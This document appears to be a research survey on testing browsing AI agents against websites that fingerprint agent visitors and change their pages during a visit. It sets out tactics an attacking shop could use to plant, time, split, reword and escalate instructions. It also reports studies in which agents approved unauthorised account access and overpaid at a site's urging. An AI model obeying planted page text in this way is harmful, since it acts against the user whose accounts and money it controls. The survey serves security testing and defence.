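# Testing Browsing Agents Against Websites That Change What They Serve During a Visit

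## How browsing agents read websites, and three ways a site can vary its pages

A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as to book a flight or compare prices, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes or gives up. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in agent. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds an agent to an existing browser, and Browser Use is an open-source framework that developers use to build their own agents.

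Browsing agents act on pages written by strangers, who can design a page to turn the agent against its user. A stranger who owns the website can also track what the agent does and adapt the next page to it, because a web server can generate a new page for each request. Test pages written in advance don't adapt this way. Testing an agent against such a site first requires knowing how the agent reads a page and how much the site's owner can observe about the agent.

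### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for under 40 pounds, and the agent finds a small online shop that an attacker owns. The agent works through the shop in a loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a turn in which the harness, the software around the model, converts the current page into input, the model returns one or more actions (go to an address, click, type, finish), and the harness carries them out in a browser. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop. The harness sends the model the task, runs every action it returns, sends back a capture of the updated screen, and repeats until the model returns no more actions.

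An agent can take several actions after a single capture of the page. On the kettle shop's home page, for example, the model might return three actions together: clicking the search box, typing "kettle" and pressing Enter. The harness performs all three before it captures the page again.

Besides the page, the model receives the user's request, standing instructions from the agent's developer, and usually some history of the visit. Harnesses differ in what that history contains. In the formal account of the loop in *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it is a list of the actions the agent has taken, and some agents do without it. In the agentic browsers described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it also includes what the agent observed at each step. The difference matters for a site that repeats a message on several pages. If the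 harness keeps old pages, a message from the first page is still in the model's input at checkout, along with whatever the checkout page adds. If it keeps only actions, the model sees only the message on the checkout page.

The harness may pass a page to the agent as raw HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is the simplified outline of headings, buttons and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. Many harnesses combine these forms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) separates agents that get only a screenshot from those that also get a numbered list of the elements they can click or fill in.

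The forms do not carry the same content. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Web* that an agent that reads only a page's code may miss words inside an image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of attacked web pages, that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter planted text. They rendered each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and if any of the four lacked the planted text, they moved the text or dropped the page. Without such a check, an agent can look robust merely because the attack never reached its model.

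### Planted instructions, and what the user's accounts add

The relevant attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker instead of the user. It is called indirect because the attacker doesn't address the agent through the user's own prompt. For example, a recipe page for leek soup might include a line at the bottom asking any AI assistant that summarises the recipe to finish with the word "marmalade". If a user asks for a summary and it ends in "marmalade", the injection worked.

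A web page can change what a browsing agent does because the user's request and the page's text reach the model as parts of one input, and the model may mistake the page's text for part of the request. OpenAI's current guide warns developers, "Page content can influence the model."

The kettle shop stocks a suitable kettle for 32 pounds, which is within the user's budget. To make more money, the owner wants the order to include a 55-pound care plan that the user never asked for. The owner plants a note on the kettle's product page telling AI shopping assistants that orders must include the plan. A program can check whether the attack succeeded by inspecting the order.

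Browsing agents are a serious target because they have access to the rest of the user's browser, so an attack can do more harm than a loss of fifty-five pounds. If the user has signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems, those sites treat every request from the agent as the user's own. Hossen tested whether an attacker could exploit this. In one scenario, an agent had to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note planted on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the work, and linked to a screen on another site where a third party was requesting access to the user's account. The agent followed the link and pressed the approval button. In a second scenario, the agent registered an outside web address to receive the account's billing events. Across both scenarios, the agent carried out the unauthorised action in all 73 attack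 runs without a defence, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the planted one.

Hossen ran both sites and treated every request from the agent's browser as the signed-in user's, without further confirmation. A real service that asked for a password at that point might have stopped some of these requests. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, are also not their makers' latest. Still, a result of 73 out of 73 leaves little doubt that the agents would click.

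How much an attacker gains depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, with access to its signed-in accounts, agents that start a clean browser on the user's machine, and agents that run in an isolated remote browser. Clean and remote browsers start signed out, but the user may sign in during the task, and some remote agents keep that sign-in for later sessions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns that an attacker could do anything the user can do in the browser, including sending money and deleting files. It advises people to let the agent work signed out whenever the task allows.

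### What the owner of a site can and cannot see

The owner of the kettle shop sees whatever reaches the shop's server. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes websites built to study visiting agents, and their set-up is a fair guide to what any owner could log. It recorded the network packets of each connection, the server's list of requests, and a description of the visitor's browser that a script on the page collected. A cookie set on the first visit linked each visitor's requests. An owner needs some link of this kind to group requests into a session, meaning one agent's visit from its first request to its last.

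A script on the page can also record what happens between requests. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used their own website to test seven agents on booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, while the page's script recorded typing, scrolling, mouse movement and clicks. Their shopping task is close to the kettle errand, since the agents search, filter, choose an item and add it to a basket. The agents usually finished a task within about three minutes.

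The attacker's log for one visit might record that the visitor opened the home page, searched for "kettle", set the price filter to a maximum of 40, opened the product page of the 32-pound kettle, and eleven seconds later added it to the basket without a care plan.

Three things are missing from that log.

- The user's instruction. The owner can guess it, though, and here a search term and a price filter give nearly all of it away.
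- The model's reasoning. Shapira and colleagues build this limit into their threat model: their attacker controls some of what the agent reads and cannot observe its queries or responses.
- The user's other tabs. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, under which a script on one site cannot read pages from another.

Taking a screenshot or copying a page's text sends nothing to the server. So when the agent puts the kettle in the basket without the plan, an owner who cannot see the model's reasoning cannot tell whether it read the note and rejected it or never received it. It would make sense to try a new argument in the first case and a new position on the page in the second, but the owner has to guess which case applies.

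The barrier that keeps a site from reading other tabs is also weaker than it looks, because the agent can work on both sides of it. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe an attack in which a malicious page frames a page from another site and plants an instruction to include the framed content in a summary, which the agent then types into the attacker's form. In January and February 2026, they carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode and found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The products may have changed since. Even if they have, a site owner who cannot read something may still get the agent to type it in, and typed text does reach the log.

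Attackers in laboratory tests often get more information than this. OpenAI trains an automated attacker against Atlas and gives it the complete reasoning and action trace of a simulated victim, which OpenAI describes as an advantage over outsiders. That makes sense for finding weaknesses early, but no real shop has this information, so the setup is less suited to estimating what one could do.

Liu and colleagues treat a site's owner and a user who can only post on the site as separate attackers, mainly because the owner can change the whole page. The owner also gets more information, which seems just as important. Someone who plants a note in a product review on a large marketplace can't see the marketplace's logs, so they have little information about visitors to respond to.

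### Three kinds of variation

The kettle shop can vary its pages in three ways, and people often run them together.

A site can vary its pages by visitor, which is called cloaking. The server infers who is visiting from the connection, the browser's properties or its behaviour, and serves different content at the same address. A person who opens the kettle's page sees the kettle and its price, while an agent also sees the note about the care plan. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested cloaking on a small internal website that showed people ordinary technical documentation and showed agents a demand for a secret key from the user's machine. The attack succeeded against Cursor, an AI code editor, with all three models tested. The test used one page and did not measure a success rate, but it shows that cloaking can work with a simple setup. The shop can choose which version to serve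 at the first request, so each agent gets the same planted text however it behaves.

The second kind of variation happens within the session. After the agent reads the product page and puts the kettle in the basket without the plan, the shop serves a basket page with a new message about the plan, worded differently and perhaps presented as an error. If the agent goes on to the checkout, the checkout page can show another. An agent that accepted the plan at the start would see neither message. A site that works this way is a responsive site, and the rule, script or model that picks its pages is the attacker policy.

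One formula separates it from a fixed suite, a test set whose attack pages somebody wrote beforehand. Let Lₙ be everything the server has logged in the session up to and including the agent's n-th request, and let pₙ be the page it sends back. For a responsive site with attacker policy A,

pₙ = A(Lₙ)

whereas in a fixed suite

pₙ = F(uₙ, sₙ)

where uₙ is the address the agent asked for and sₙ is the ordinary state of the site. The ordinary state needs a word of explanation, because honest shops also change with what the visitor does. A basket page lists a kettle once there is a kettle in the basket, and a fixed suite can reproduce that. What it cannot do is choose the planted text from the agent's conduct. It may well have a second note waiting on the basket page, but every agent that opens the basket gets that note, including one that has already bought the plan.

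Some of the best evidence on whether responding during a visit helps the attacker comes from research on coding agents, which write and run software. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked these agents by planting instructions in the messages of a live service that the agent's program had to call. In one experiment they kept the planted text byte-for-byte identical and changed only where the agent met it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9 per cent of runs when the text was in a static file, 35.6 per cent when it was in a log, and 93.3 per cent when it came back as an error message straight after the agent's own action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 per cent.

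Because the wording never changed, this measures the value of delivering text at the right moment, but not the value of choosing the words based on what the agent did earlier. Fu and colleagues showed separately that a live attacker can choose words this way. Applying the figures to shopping is a guess, but a reasonable one, because an agent has to deal with a checkout error to finish the job, just as it does with a failed program call.

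The third kind of variation happens between visits. The agent buys the kettle, declines the plan and leaves. That evening the owner reads the log and rewrites the note, and the next agent, which has no information about the first visit, sees the new version. In the formula, the owner has replaced A with a better A after the session ended. In testing, this is called between-run adaptation. Chen and colleagues revised planted instructions after each failed attempt, resetting the test environment every time, and raised the attack's success rate from a few per cent of tasks to as much as 95.41 per cent. The planted instructions were fixed before each run began, so their term for the attack, "adaptive", is fair but does not mean that the pages respond to the agent as it browses.

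The shop can do all three at once, but they have different requirements. Revising pages between visits takes many visits from agents similar enough that a lesson from one applies to the next, and the owner loses a victim with each failure. Responding within the session requires only the current agent, but the shop has perhaps three minutes to do it.

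## How a website recognises that its visitor is an AI agent

Site owners were serving different pages to machines and people, a practice called cloaking, long before browsing agents existed. Zychlinski describes how they used it to fool search engines. An owner who wanted a better ranking checked whether a visitor was Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search index, and gave it a page written to rank well while people got the ordinary one. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, checked each visitor's address against lists of networks that belong to security companies. They showed those visitors something harmless and showed people the fake login page. Sites that target browsing agents give the agent the harmful page and give people and security scanners a harmless one, so hardly anyone who might report the site sees the problem.

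To do this, the owner of the kettle shop has to tell agents from people. The technique, called fingerprinting, identifies a visitor's software from the traces it leaves. Before the server sends the first page, it receives the visitor's network address, then a greeting that sets up encryption, then the request itself, which includes a few lines in which the browser describes itself. Once the page has loaded, a script can collect more information, and later it can record typing, scrolling and clicking.

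### What the server has before it sends a page

Web requests normally carry a "user agent", a line of text naming the browser or program that sent the request. The term is much older than AI agents and is unrelated to them. Some AI companies' programs identify themselves in this line. For example, when a ChatGPT user asks about a web page, OpenAI may fetch it with a simple program whose user agent is ChatGPT-User. A website owner can detect these visitors with a single rule on the server.

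SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests of a rule like this. SPLX sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results. In the first test, it made a pleasant portfolio site for an invented designer, but served AI visitors a different page at the same address, describing her as a saboteur with a string of failed projects. Atlas repeated this as fact. In the second, SPLX published the résumés of five invented job candidates and inflated one of them for AI visitors only. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave Atlas the résumés that people would see, as local files, she got 26 points and came last. The other four candidates' scores stayed the same, which suggests that the inflated résumé caused the difference, not the switch to local files.

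SPLX published one ranking for each version and did not say how many times it ran each test. Its pages contained false information but no planted instructions, so the tests show that Atlas believed what it read, not that it would have bought a care plan. The rule may well have caught a page fetcher rather than a browsing agent. SPLX writes that Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode", and Fayolle and colleagues found that assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity typically fetch pages with a bare request and run no scripts. Agents that work in a real browser often send the same user agent as any other copy of Chrome, as Wang and colleagues point out in *FP-Agent*, so an agent clicking through the kettle shop could have got past the rule.

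Some browsing agents identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI runs on its own remote machines, signs its requests so that sites can verify where they come from. A site that wants to serve agents different content can use the same signature to recognise them. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues from Google DeepMind, warns that requiring agents to disclose their identity would give attackers an opportunity to serve them tailored attacks.

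Other lines in the request can expose an agent that sends an ordinary user agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The researchers sent each agent through seven pages of their own website 30 times. Their system, MARK, logs the connection, the request and the visitor's behaviour. In 89 per cent of Browser Use's requests, the lines that state the type of request were in a combination that no real browser produces. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent lines naming "headless" Chrome, which runs without a window, and left out the preferred language. Only Skyvern's requests came close to a person's.

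A visitor's network address mainly helps a website recognise agents that run in the cloud. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's network, which few people browse from. Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use avoid this by routing their traffic through household internet connections. Each agent's visits came from more than 30 networks, and a commercial reputation service flagged 2 per cent or fewer of the addresses as belonging to data centres. An agent that runs on the user's own computer has the user's address.

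When a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection using the TLS protocol, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. ChatGPT Agent's list was unique in Fayolle and colleagues' data and identified it every time. Agents that control the user's own Chrome mostly sent the same lists as Chrome does when a person is using it. Kang and colleagues found that their agents split into two groups by the order in which they listed two encryption methods, which they attribute to the host machine's processor. Part of an agent's apparent fingerprint may therefore come from the computer it runs on.

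Agents in the user's own browser are the hardest to recognise at the first request, and they are also the most valuable targets because they have access to the user's signed-in accounts. An owner who wants to reach them without showing the note to everyone therefore has to send at least one clean page first.

### What a script can read once the page has loaded

A script on the shop's home page can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and permission states that the browser reports. Cloud agents stand out because they run on standardised machines. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues got the same two values on a different website, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either laboratory.

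Fayolle and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence contributes by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on fingerprints from 1,370 visits. It identified the right tool for 45 per cent of visits from the TLS greeting alone, 60 per cent from the network address and 93 per cent from browser properties. With all the evidence combined, it reached 99.3 per cent and could separate all six agents from people and from one another.

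However, the people in that experiment were the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. A real shop's customers use thousands of combinations of device and browser, and some of them will look odd. Wang and colleagues had a better comparison group, 56 students on their own computers, and got weaker results from browser properties, with an F1 of about 0.82. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that category.) On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn against expecting this in practice, because the students and the agents used different machines, whereas an agent in a customer's browser would have the properties of that customer's laptop.

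Some tools offer a stealth mode that is supposed to hide the automation, but Fayolle and colleagues found that it often backfired. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a bot check that runs without a puzzle, let the crawler Crawl4AI and the cloud version of Browser Use through in ordinary mode but blocked both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode invents a page that the visitor supposedly came from and reports a permission setting that doesn't exist in the standard. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation. A disguise must be consistent across every layer, and changing one value tends to contradict another. Claude for Chrome, which works in an ordinary browser and has no documented disguise, passed every bot check in the study when it ran on the Sonnet 4.5 model. The classifier could still tell it apart from the researchers.

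### How the visitor types, scrolls and clicks

Behaviour takes longer to collect, but it separates agents from people much better than browser properties do. Wang and colleagues logged 1,000 visits from each of seven agents. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet paste whole phrases into a text field. Claude for Chrome changes the field's contents directly unless the user asks it to type. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus press keys, but the gaps between keystrokes average 1 to 10 milliseconds, and are far shorter and more regular than a person's. Agents also scroll in jumps, while people scroll smoothly. A classifier using only this kind of behaviour had an F1 above 0.999. The full system detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

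Kang and colleagues got a perfect score identifying agents from their behaviour, but their website made this easier. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor opened. An agent surely behaves more uniformly on one small site under one fixed prompt than it does across real tasks.

| Evidence | When the site has it | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (F1) | Wang and colleagues (F1) |
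|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Before the request | 0.60 | – | – |
| TLS greeting | Before the request | 0.45 | 0.74 | – |
| Request lines | With each request | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser properties | After the first page loads | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | Grows during the visit | – | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Combined | | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns come from different agents and websites, and Fayolle and colleagues count the request lines among the browser properties, so only the rough order of the rows is very informative.

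Most of these scores also describe complete visits, when the site owner can no longer choose what to serve. Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the first few requests. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 of just over 0.6, mostly from the TLS greeting and the request lines. Behaviour contributed little at first but then improved faster than anything else. Request timing scored only about 0.3 early on, compared with 0.85 over a whole visit. Kang and colleagues suggest that site owners who want to keep agents away from their content use a gate, an unimportant page that collects evidence before the site decides what to serve. An attacker could use the kettle shop's home page in the same way.

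### Which model is driving the agent

So far the owner has learned that the visitor is an agent, and perhaps which product it is. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that a site already knew this visitor was an agent and tested whether it could also identify the underlying model. They ran 14 models through the same harness, Midscene.js, on research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A script recorded only clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, with their times.

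Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of up to 0.96 is the score for one easily recognised model, and the lowest score was 0.45, for a small model on a shopping task. The models were recognisable mostly by how long they paused before acting and how much the pauses varied.

One defence is for the agent to wait a random time before each action. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this, the classifier's score dropped sharply, but a new classifier trained on delayed visits recovered most of the loss by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. They also tried telling the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure. In that test, with four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44 and rose to 0.96 after retraining. An attacker can therefore undo both defences by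 running the defended agent on the shop's own pages, which is possible with any agent on public sale.

Changing the harness lowered the classifier's score far more. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on visits from Midscene.js and tested on the same models in Browser Use, or the reverse, scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would give 0.17. When trained on visits from both harnesses, it scored between 0.74 and 0.81. So the site recognises a pairing of model and harness, and the attacker needs examples of each pairing. The examples must also come from the right website, since training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon gave an F1 of only 0.30. This is a small obstacle for the owner of the kettle shop, who can send agents through their own shop. Collecting all the visits for the study took about three days and 2,890 dollars in model fees, and retraining took about three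 seconds.

The slow build-up of evidence matters more. Averaged over the task sets, F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.41 after 30, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete visits. Every key press is an event, so an agent that types "kettle" and presses Enter produces seven, while one that pastes the word produces fewer. A short purchase might be over before the site's owner has a good idea which model is visiting.

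Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that an attacker who identifies the model could pick an injection known to work on it, and that an auditor who checked the site with a different model would then see nothing wrong. Both points are plausible, but the study included no attacks on agents, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain.

### Why the best page changes during a visit

The owner of the kettle shop would like agents to see the note about the care plan and people not to see it. Whether to show it on the next page depends on how likely it is that the visitor is an agent. Call this probability qₙ, the owner's estimate from Lₙ, the server's log up to the n-th request. If showing the note to an agent earns g on average, and showing it to a person costs c in lost sales and complaints, the note is worth showing when

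qₙ · g > (1 − qₙ) · c, which is the same as qₙ > c / (c + g).

Suppose one agent in five falls for the note and the shop counts the full 55 pounds as profit, so g is 11 pounds. If showing the note to a person costs the shop 99 pounds on average, the threshold is 99/(99 + 11), or 0.9.

Claude for Chrome now visits the shop from a customer's home connection. Its address, TLS handshake and user agent all look like an ordinary person's, so qₙ is low and the shop sends a clean home page. The agent then searches for a kettle in its usual way, which fills in the search box without any key presses. This raises qₙ above 0.9 and changes which page is best for the shop to send, so the product page comes with the note.

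Whether a site recognises an agent can also depend on the agent's route to a page. If the same agent had followed a link straight to the product page, the shop would have had only the connection and the request to identify it by, and would have sent the clean version. A tester who opens the product page directly may therefore see only the clean version, even with the right agent.

Franklin and colleagues call this kind of attack "dynamic cloaking". They describe a site that adds the trap while the page is being rendered, after detecting patterns of interaction typical of agents. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap in the paper has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". For dynamic cloaking, the paper cites Zychlinski's test with a code editor. That test made the attack easier, since the page that demanded the secret key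 also explained how to retrieve it. After the agent complied, the site was to hand over the real documentation so that the user would not suspect anything. Zychlinski gives no figures for how reliably the server distinguished agents from people, and SPLX's rule relied on the user agent alone. Neither tested a site that changes its pages in response to the agent's behaviour, although the fingerprinting studies suggest that such a site is feasible.

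### How often the owner would be wrong

A site whose detector does well in laboratory tests can still show the note mostly to people. Suppose the shop has 1,000 visitors, 10 of them agents, and the detector catches every agent but also flags 2 per cent of people. It flags 10 agents and about 20 people, so about two-thirds of the visitors who see the note are human. Browsers and password managers also fill in forms without key presses, so false alarms seem likely for people who use them this way. None of the studies measured false alarms on the mixed traffic of a real shop.

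How much this worries the owner depends on c. A visible note addressed to AI assistants would alarm customers, so c is high. If the owner hides the note where people don't look, c is close to zero, the threshold drops with it, and the owner might as well show the note to everyone. The owner then recognises agents mostly to keep the note away from security scanners. However, text that people can't see may also be missing from the screenshots that some agents rely on.

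Fingerprints also go out of date. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within their four months of measurement, and Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents. New models are a harder problem for anyone trying to identify which model is visiting. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could tell that its visits came from none of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing, most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task set. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, so the classifier tended to mistake it for a model it had been trained on.

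Mistaking one model for another harms the shop less than showing the note to a customer. If the owner picks a note that suits the wrong model, the agent will probably continue to the basket, where the shop can try another note.

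## How planted instructions can be staged, reworded and escalated as the agent acts

Once the owner of the kettle shop is fairly sure that the visitor is an agent, the owner still has to get it to add the 55-pound care plan to its order. On a responsive site, the attacker policy can determine during the visit when a request appears, how much it includes and what follows a refusal. Five moves cover most of the policy's options.

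| Move | Trigger in the shop's log | What the shop changes | What the move exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The agent has searched, filtered and put the kettle in the basket | The care plan appears for the first time on the basket page | An agent well into a task tends to carry on |
| Split | The agent has taken one harmless step that a page asked for | The next page asks for the next step | Each step looks harmless without the others |
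| Reword | The agent has passed a note without acting on it | A later page makes the same request with another reason or in another position | An agent that ignores one wording may follow another |
| Make it a requirement | The agent tries to move on without the plan | A login, a check or an error stands between the agent and the checkout | The agent has to deal with an obstacle to finish the job |
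| Stop | The agent closes a message, goes back or starts to leave | The remaining pages are clean | A wary agent may warn the user, and one that sees nothing more may still buy the kettle |

The owner can combine these moves. The shop might offer the plan as an option at the basket, then make it a condition of checkout if the agent declines. All five moves happen between one page and the next. A page that changes while the model is still processing it raises separate problems.

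None of the closest studies tested an agent on a website that chose each page based on the agent's behaviour. Some planted a prepared sequence of texts, some rewrote the texts between runs, and one let an attacker respond to a model without a browser. How far each result applies to the kettle shop therefore depends on what the attacker could see and when the text could change.

### Waiting until the agent is deep in the task

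The site's owner might hope that an agent with a kettle in its basket will accept one more step because it has nearly finished. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *WebTrap*. They gave a model records of an agent's path through a set of folders, cut off at different depths, and measured whether the model would continue in the same direction and whether it could tell if the path was right. The model was more likely to continue on deeper paths, even wrong ones, a tendency they call "action inertia". It was also worse at recognising correct paths as correct when they were deeper.

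Inertia can also work against the attacker. An agent that is buying a kettle without a care plan will tend to keep doing so. Inertia helps the attacker only after the agent has taken a step toward what the attacker wants, so waiting to make the main request probably works best when a smaller request comes first.

An attacker who waits also risks the agent finishing first. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted text in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 tasks for each position. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the attack succeeded in 60 per cent of runs at the first call, 20 per cent at the second, 10 per cent at the third and none after that. Most of the drop came from agents that finished before they reached the text, which happened in 13 of 20 runs at both the second and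 third calls. Among runs that reached the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The success rate still falls, but seven runs at each of the later two calls are too few to settle much. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the text at any position.

An agent buying from the kettle shop is less likely to finish before the planted instruction appears, because it has to go through the basket and the checkout. An agent that is only comparing prices will leave after the product page, though. Adding the kettle to the basket is therefore a better trigger for the owner to use than the number of pages the agent has opened.

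The owner could also try to make the visit longer. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text that led agents to believe their work was unfinished, using invented milestones, progress scores and extra checks. Across eight models, agents took 3.57 times as many steps on average and up to 25 times as many. The attacker prepared all the text beforehand and could not watch the run. The attack worked less well on tasks with a clear end, such as mathematics problems, than on open-ended ones. Buying a kettle for under 40 pounds has a fairly clear end, so I expect a smaller effect there than on researching kettles.

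### Splitting the request into small steps

The main WebTrap attack spreads one request over three pages. The researchers built simplified copies of GitLab and Reddit in which the agent had to click through to a particular page and answer a question about it. The attacker wanted the agent to do something else in a separate restricted area, such as add an access key to an account. The attacker knew the layout of the ordinary pages and could plant text on up to three of them, but did not know the user's task or what the restricted area looked like inside.

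The text on the starting page only steers the agent in a certain direction. Another text, about two-thirds of the way along, presents the attacker's task as something to finish before the user's. The last text, at the entrance to the restricted area, tells the agent to carry out the attacker's task and then return to the user's. In the kettle shop, the product page might send the agent to a delivery page that says orders need cover, and text in the basket might then tell the agent to add the plan.

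With DeepSeek-V3.1 and one run for each of 24 GitLab tasks, WebTrap got the agent to complete the attacker's whole task in 67 per cent of runs on long routes, 58 per cent on medium ones and 50 per cent on short ones. The best rival attack, a single text written with knowledge of the user's task, reached 58, 25 and 29 per cent. The difference on long routes is only two runs out of 24. WebTrap had a clearer advantage in hiding the attack by letting the agent finish the user's task too, which leaves the user little reason to check what else it did. Across 126 runs on long routes in both copies, the agent completed both tasks in 48 per cent, against 17 per cent for the single text.

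Liu and colleagues also removed one text at a time on the long GitLab routes. Success fell from 67 per cent to 33 without the opening text, 38 without the middle one and 13 without the last. All three contribute, but each text also directs the agent to the next, so removing one breaks the route. The test therefore can't show whether agents obeyed the last text more readily because they had obeyed the earlier ones.

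The WebTrap attacker does not observe the run. A model writes the three texts beforehand, so an agent that ignores the first may still come across the other two, unchanged. In the terms used earlier, WebTrap is a fixed suite with a carefully planned layout.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker far more information. The benchmark has 644 test cases and five kinds of attack that unfold over several turns. Two of the five work through the user's own messages, which a site owner can't write. In another, task injection, planted text leads the agent to the harmful action through a harmless one, such as searching the mailbox before sending an email. Compared with a single stock message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first, task injection raised the attack success rate from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent with GPT-4o and from 2.1 to 21.5 per cent with GPT-5.1. The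 rate barely changed with Gemini 3 Flash (41.0 to 43.1 per cent), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed either version.

After each failed run, a rewriting model reads all of the agent's tool calls and reasoning, identifies the step that failed and edits the text for that step. The text therefore changes only between runs, and the attacker uses reasoning that no website can see. The stock message wasn't revised this way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the request. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the rounds of revision separately, success rose steeply with more turns and more gradually with more revision. That favours splitting as the explanation, although part of the steep rise is trivial because their count starts at zero turns, where no attack can succeed.

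Another AgentLAB attack, objective drifting, is closer to what a real shop might do. A shopping agent is told to prefer cheap products, and the attacker fills search results and product pages with text that praises quality or claims that the user's preferences have changed. In one example, the user wanted a T-shirt for under 70 dollars, and the agent paid 13.71 dollars on clean pages but 49.99 on attacked ones. The attack succeeded in 73.7 per cent of cases with GPT-5.1, 15.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 resisted task injection much better than this slower attack. The text builds up as the agent browses, but the procedure doesn't include pages that react to the agent's clicks.

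An attacker can also split the sentence itself into two fragments, neither of which is a complete instruction, and plant them with a cue for the agent to combine them. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack. It succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases, against 32.8 per cent for an attack that used the same search procedure but kept the instruction whole. Only the split version included filler text, about 8,000 tokens of it, which may explain part of the gap. The attacker sees the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment, and rewrites the fragments between runs.

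The attack also worked when the fragments arrived in separate tool results, which suggests that a shop could put them on separate pages. Splitting them across pages would fail with a harness that keeps only the agent's actions, unless the agent wrote the first fragment down.

### Rewording after the agent ignores a note

The wording of a request can matter a good deal. Rashidi also kept the planted text at the first tool call and changed only the wording of the request. A plain request succeeded in 25 per cent of 20 runs, an official-sounding one in 60 per cent, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 75 per cent. None of the wordings differed significantly from the official-sounding one, so their order is uncertain, but the spread is wide enough to give a site owner a reason to try again with different wording.

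The best evidence on attackers who retry comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026). Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a small office job, such as extracting action items from a meeting transcript, while an attacking model controls part of the input. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds, and before writing each new input it sees its earlier attempts, the defending model's full replies and feedback from the scoring program. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

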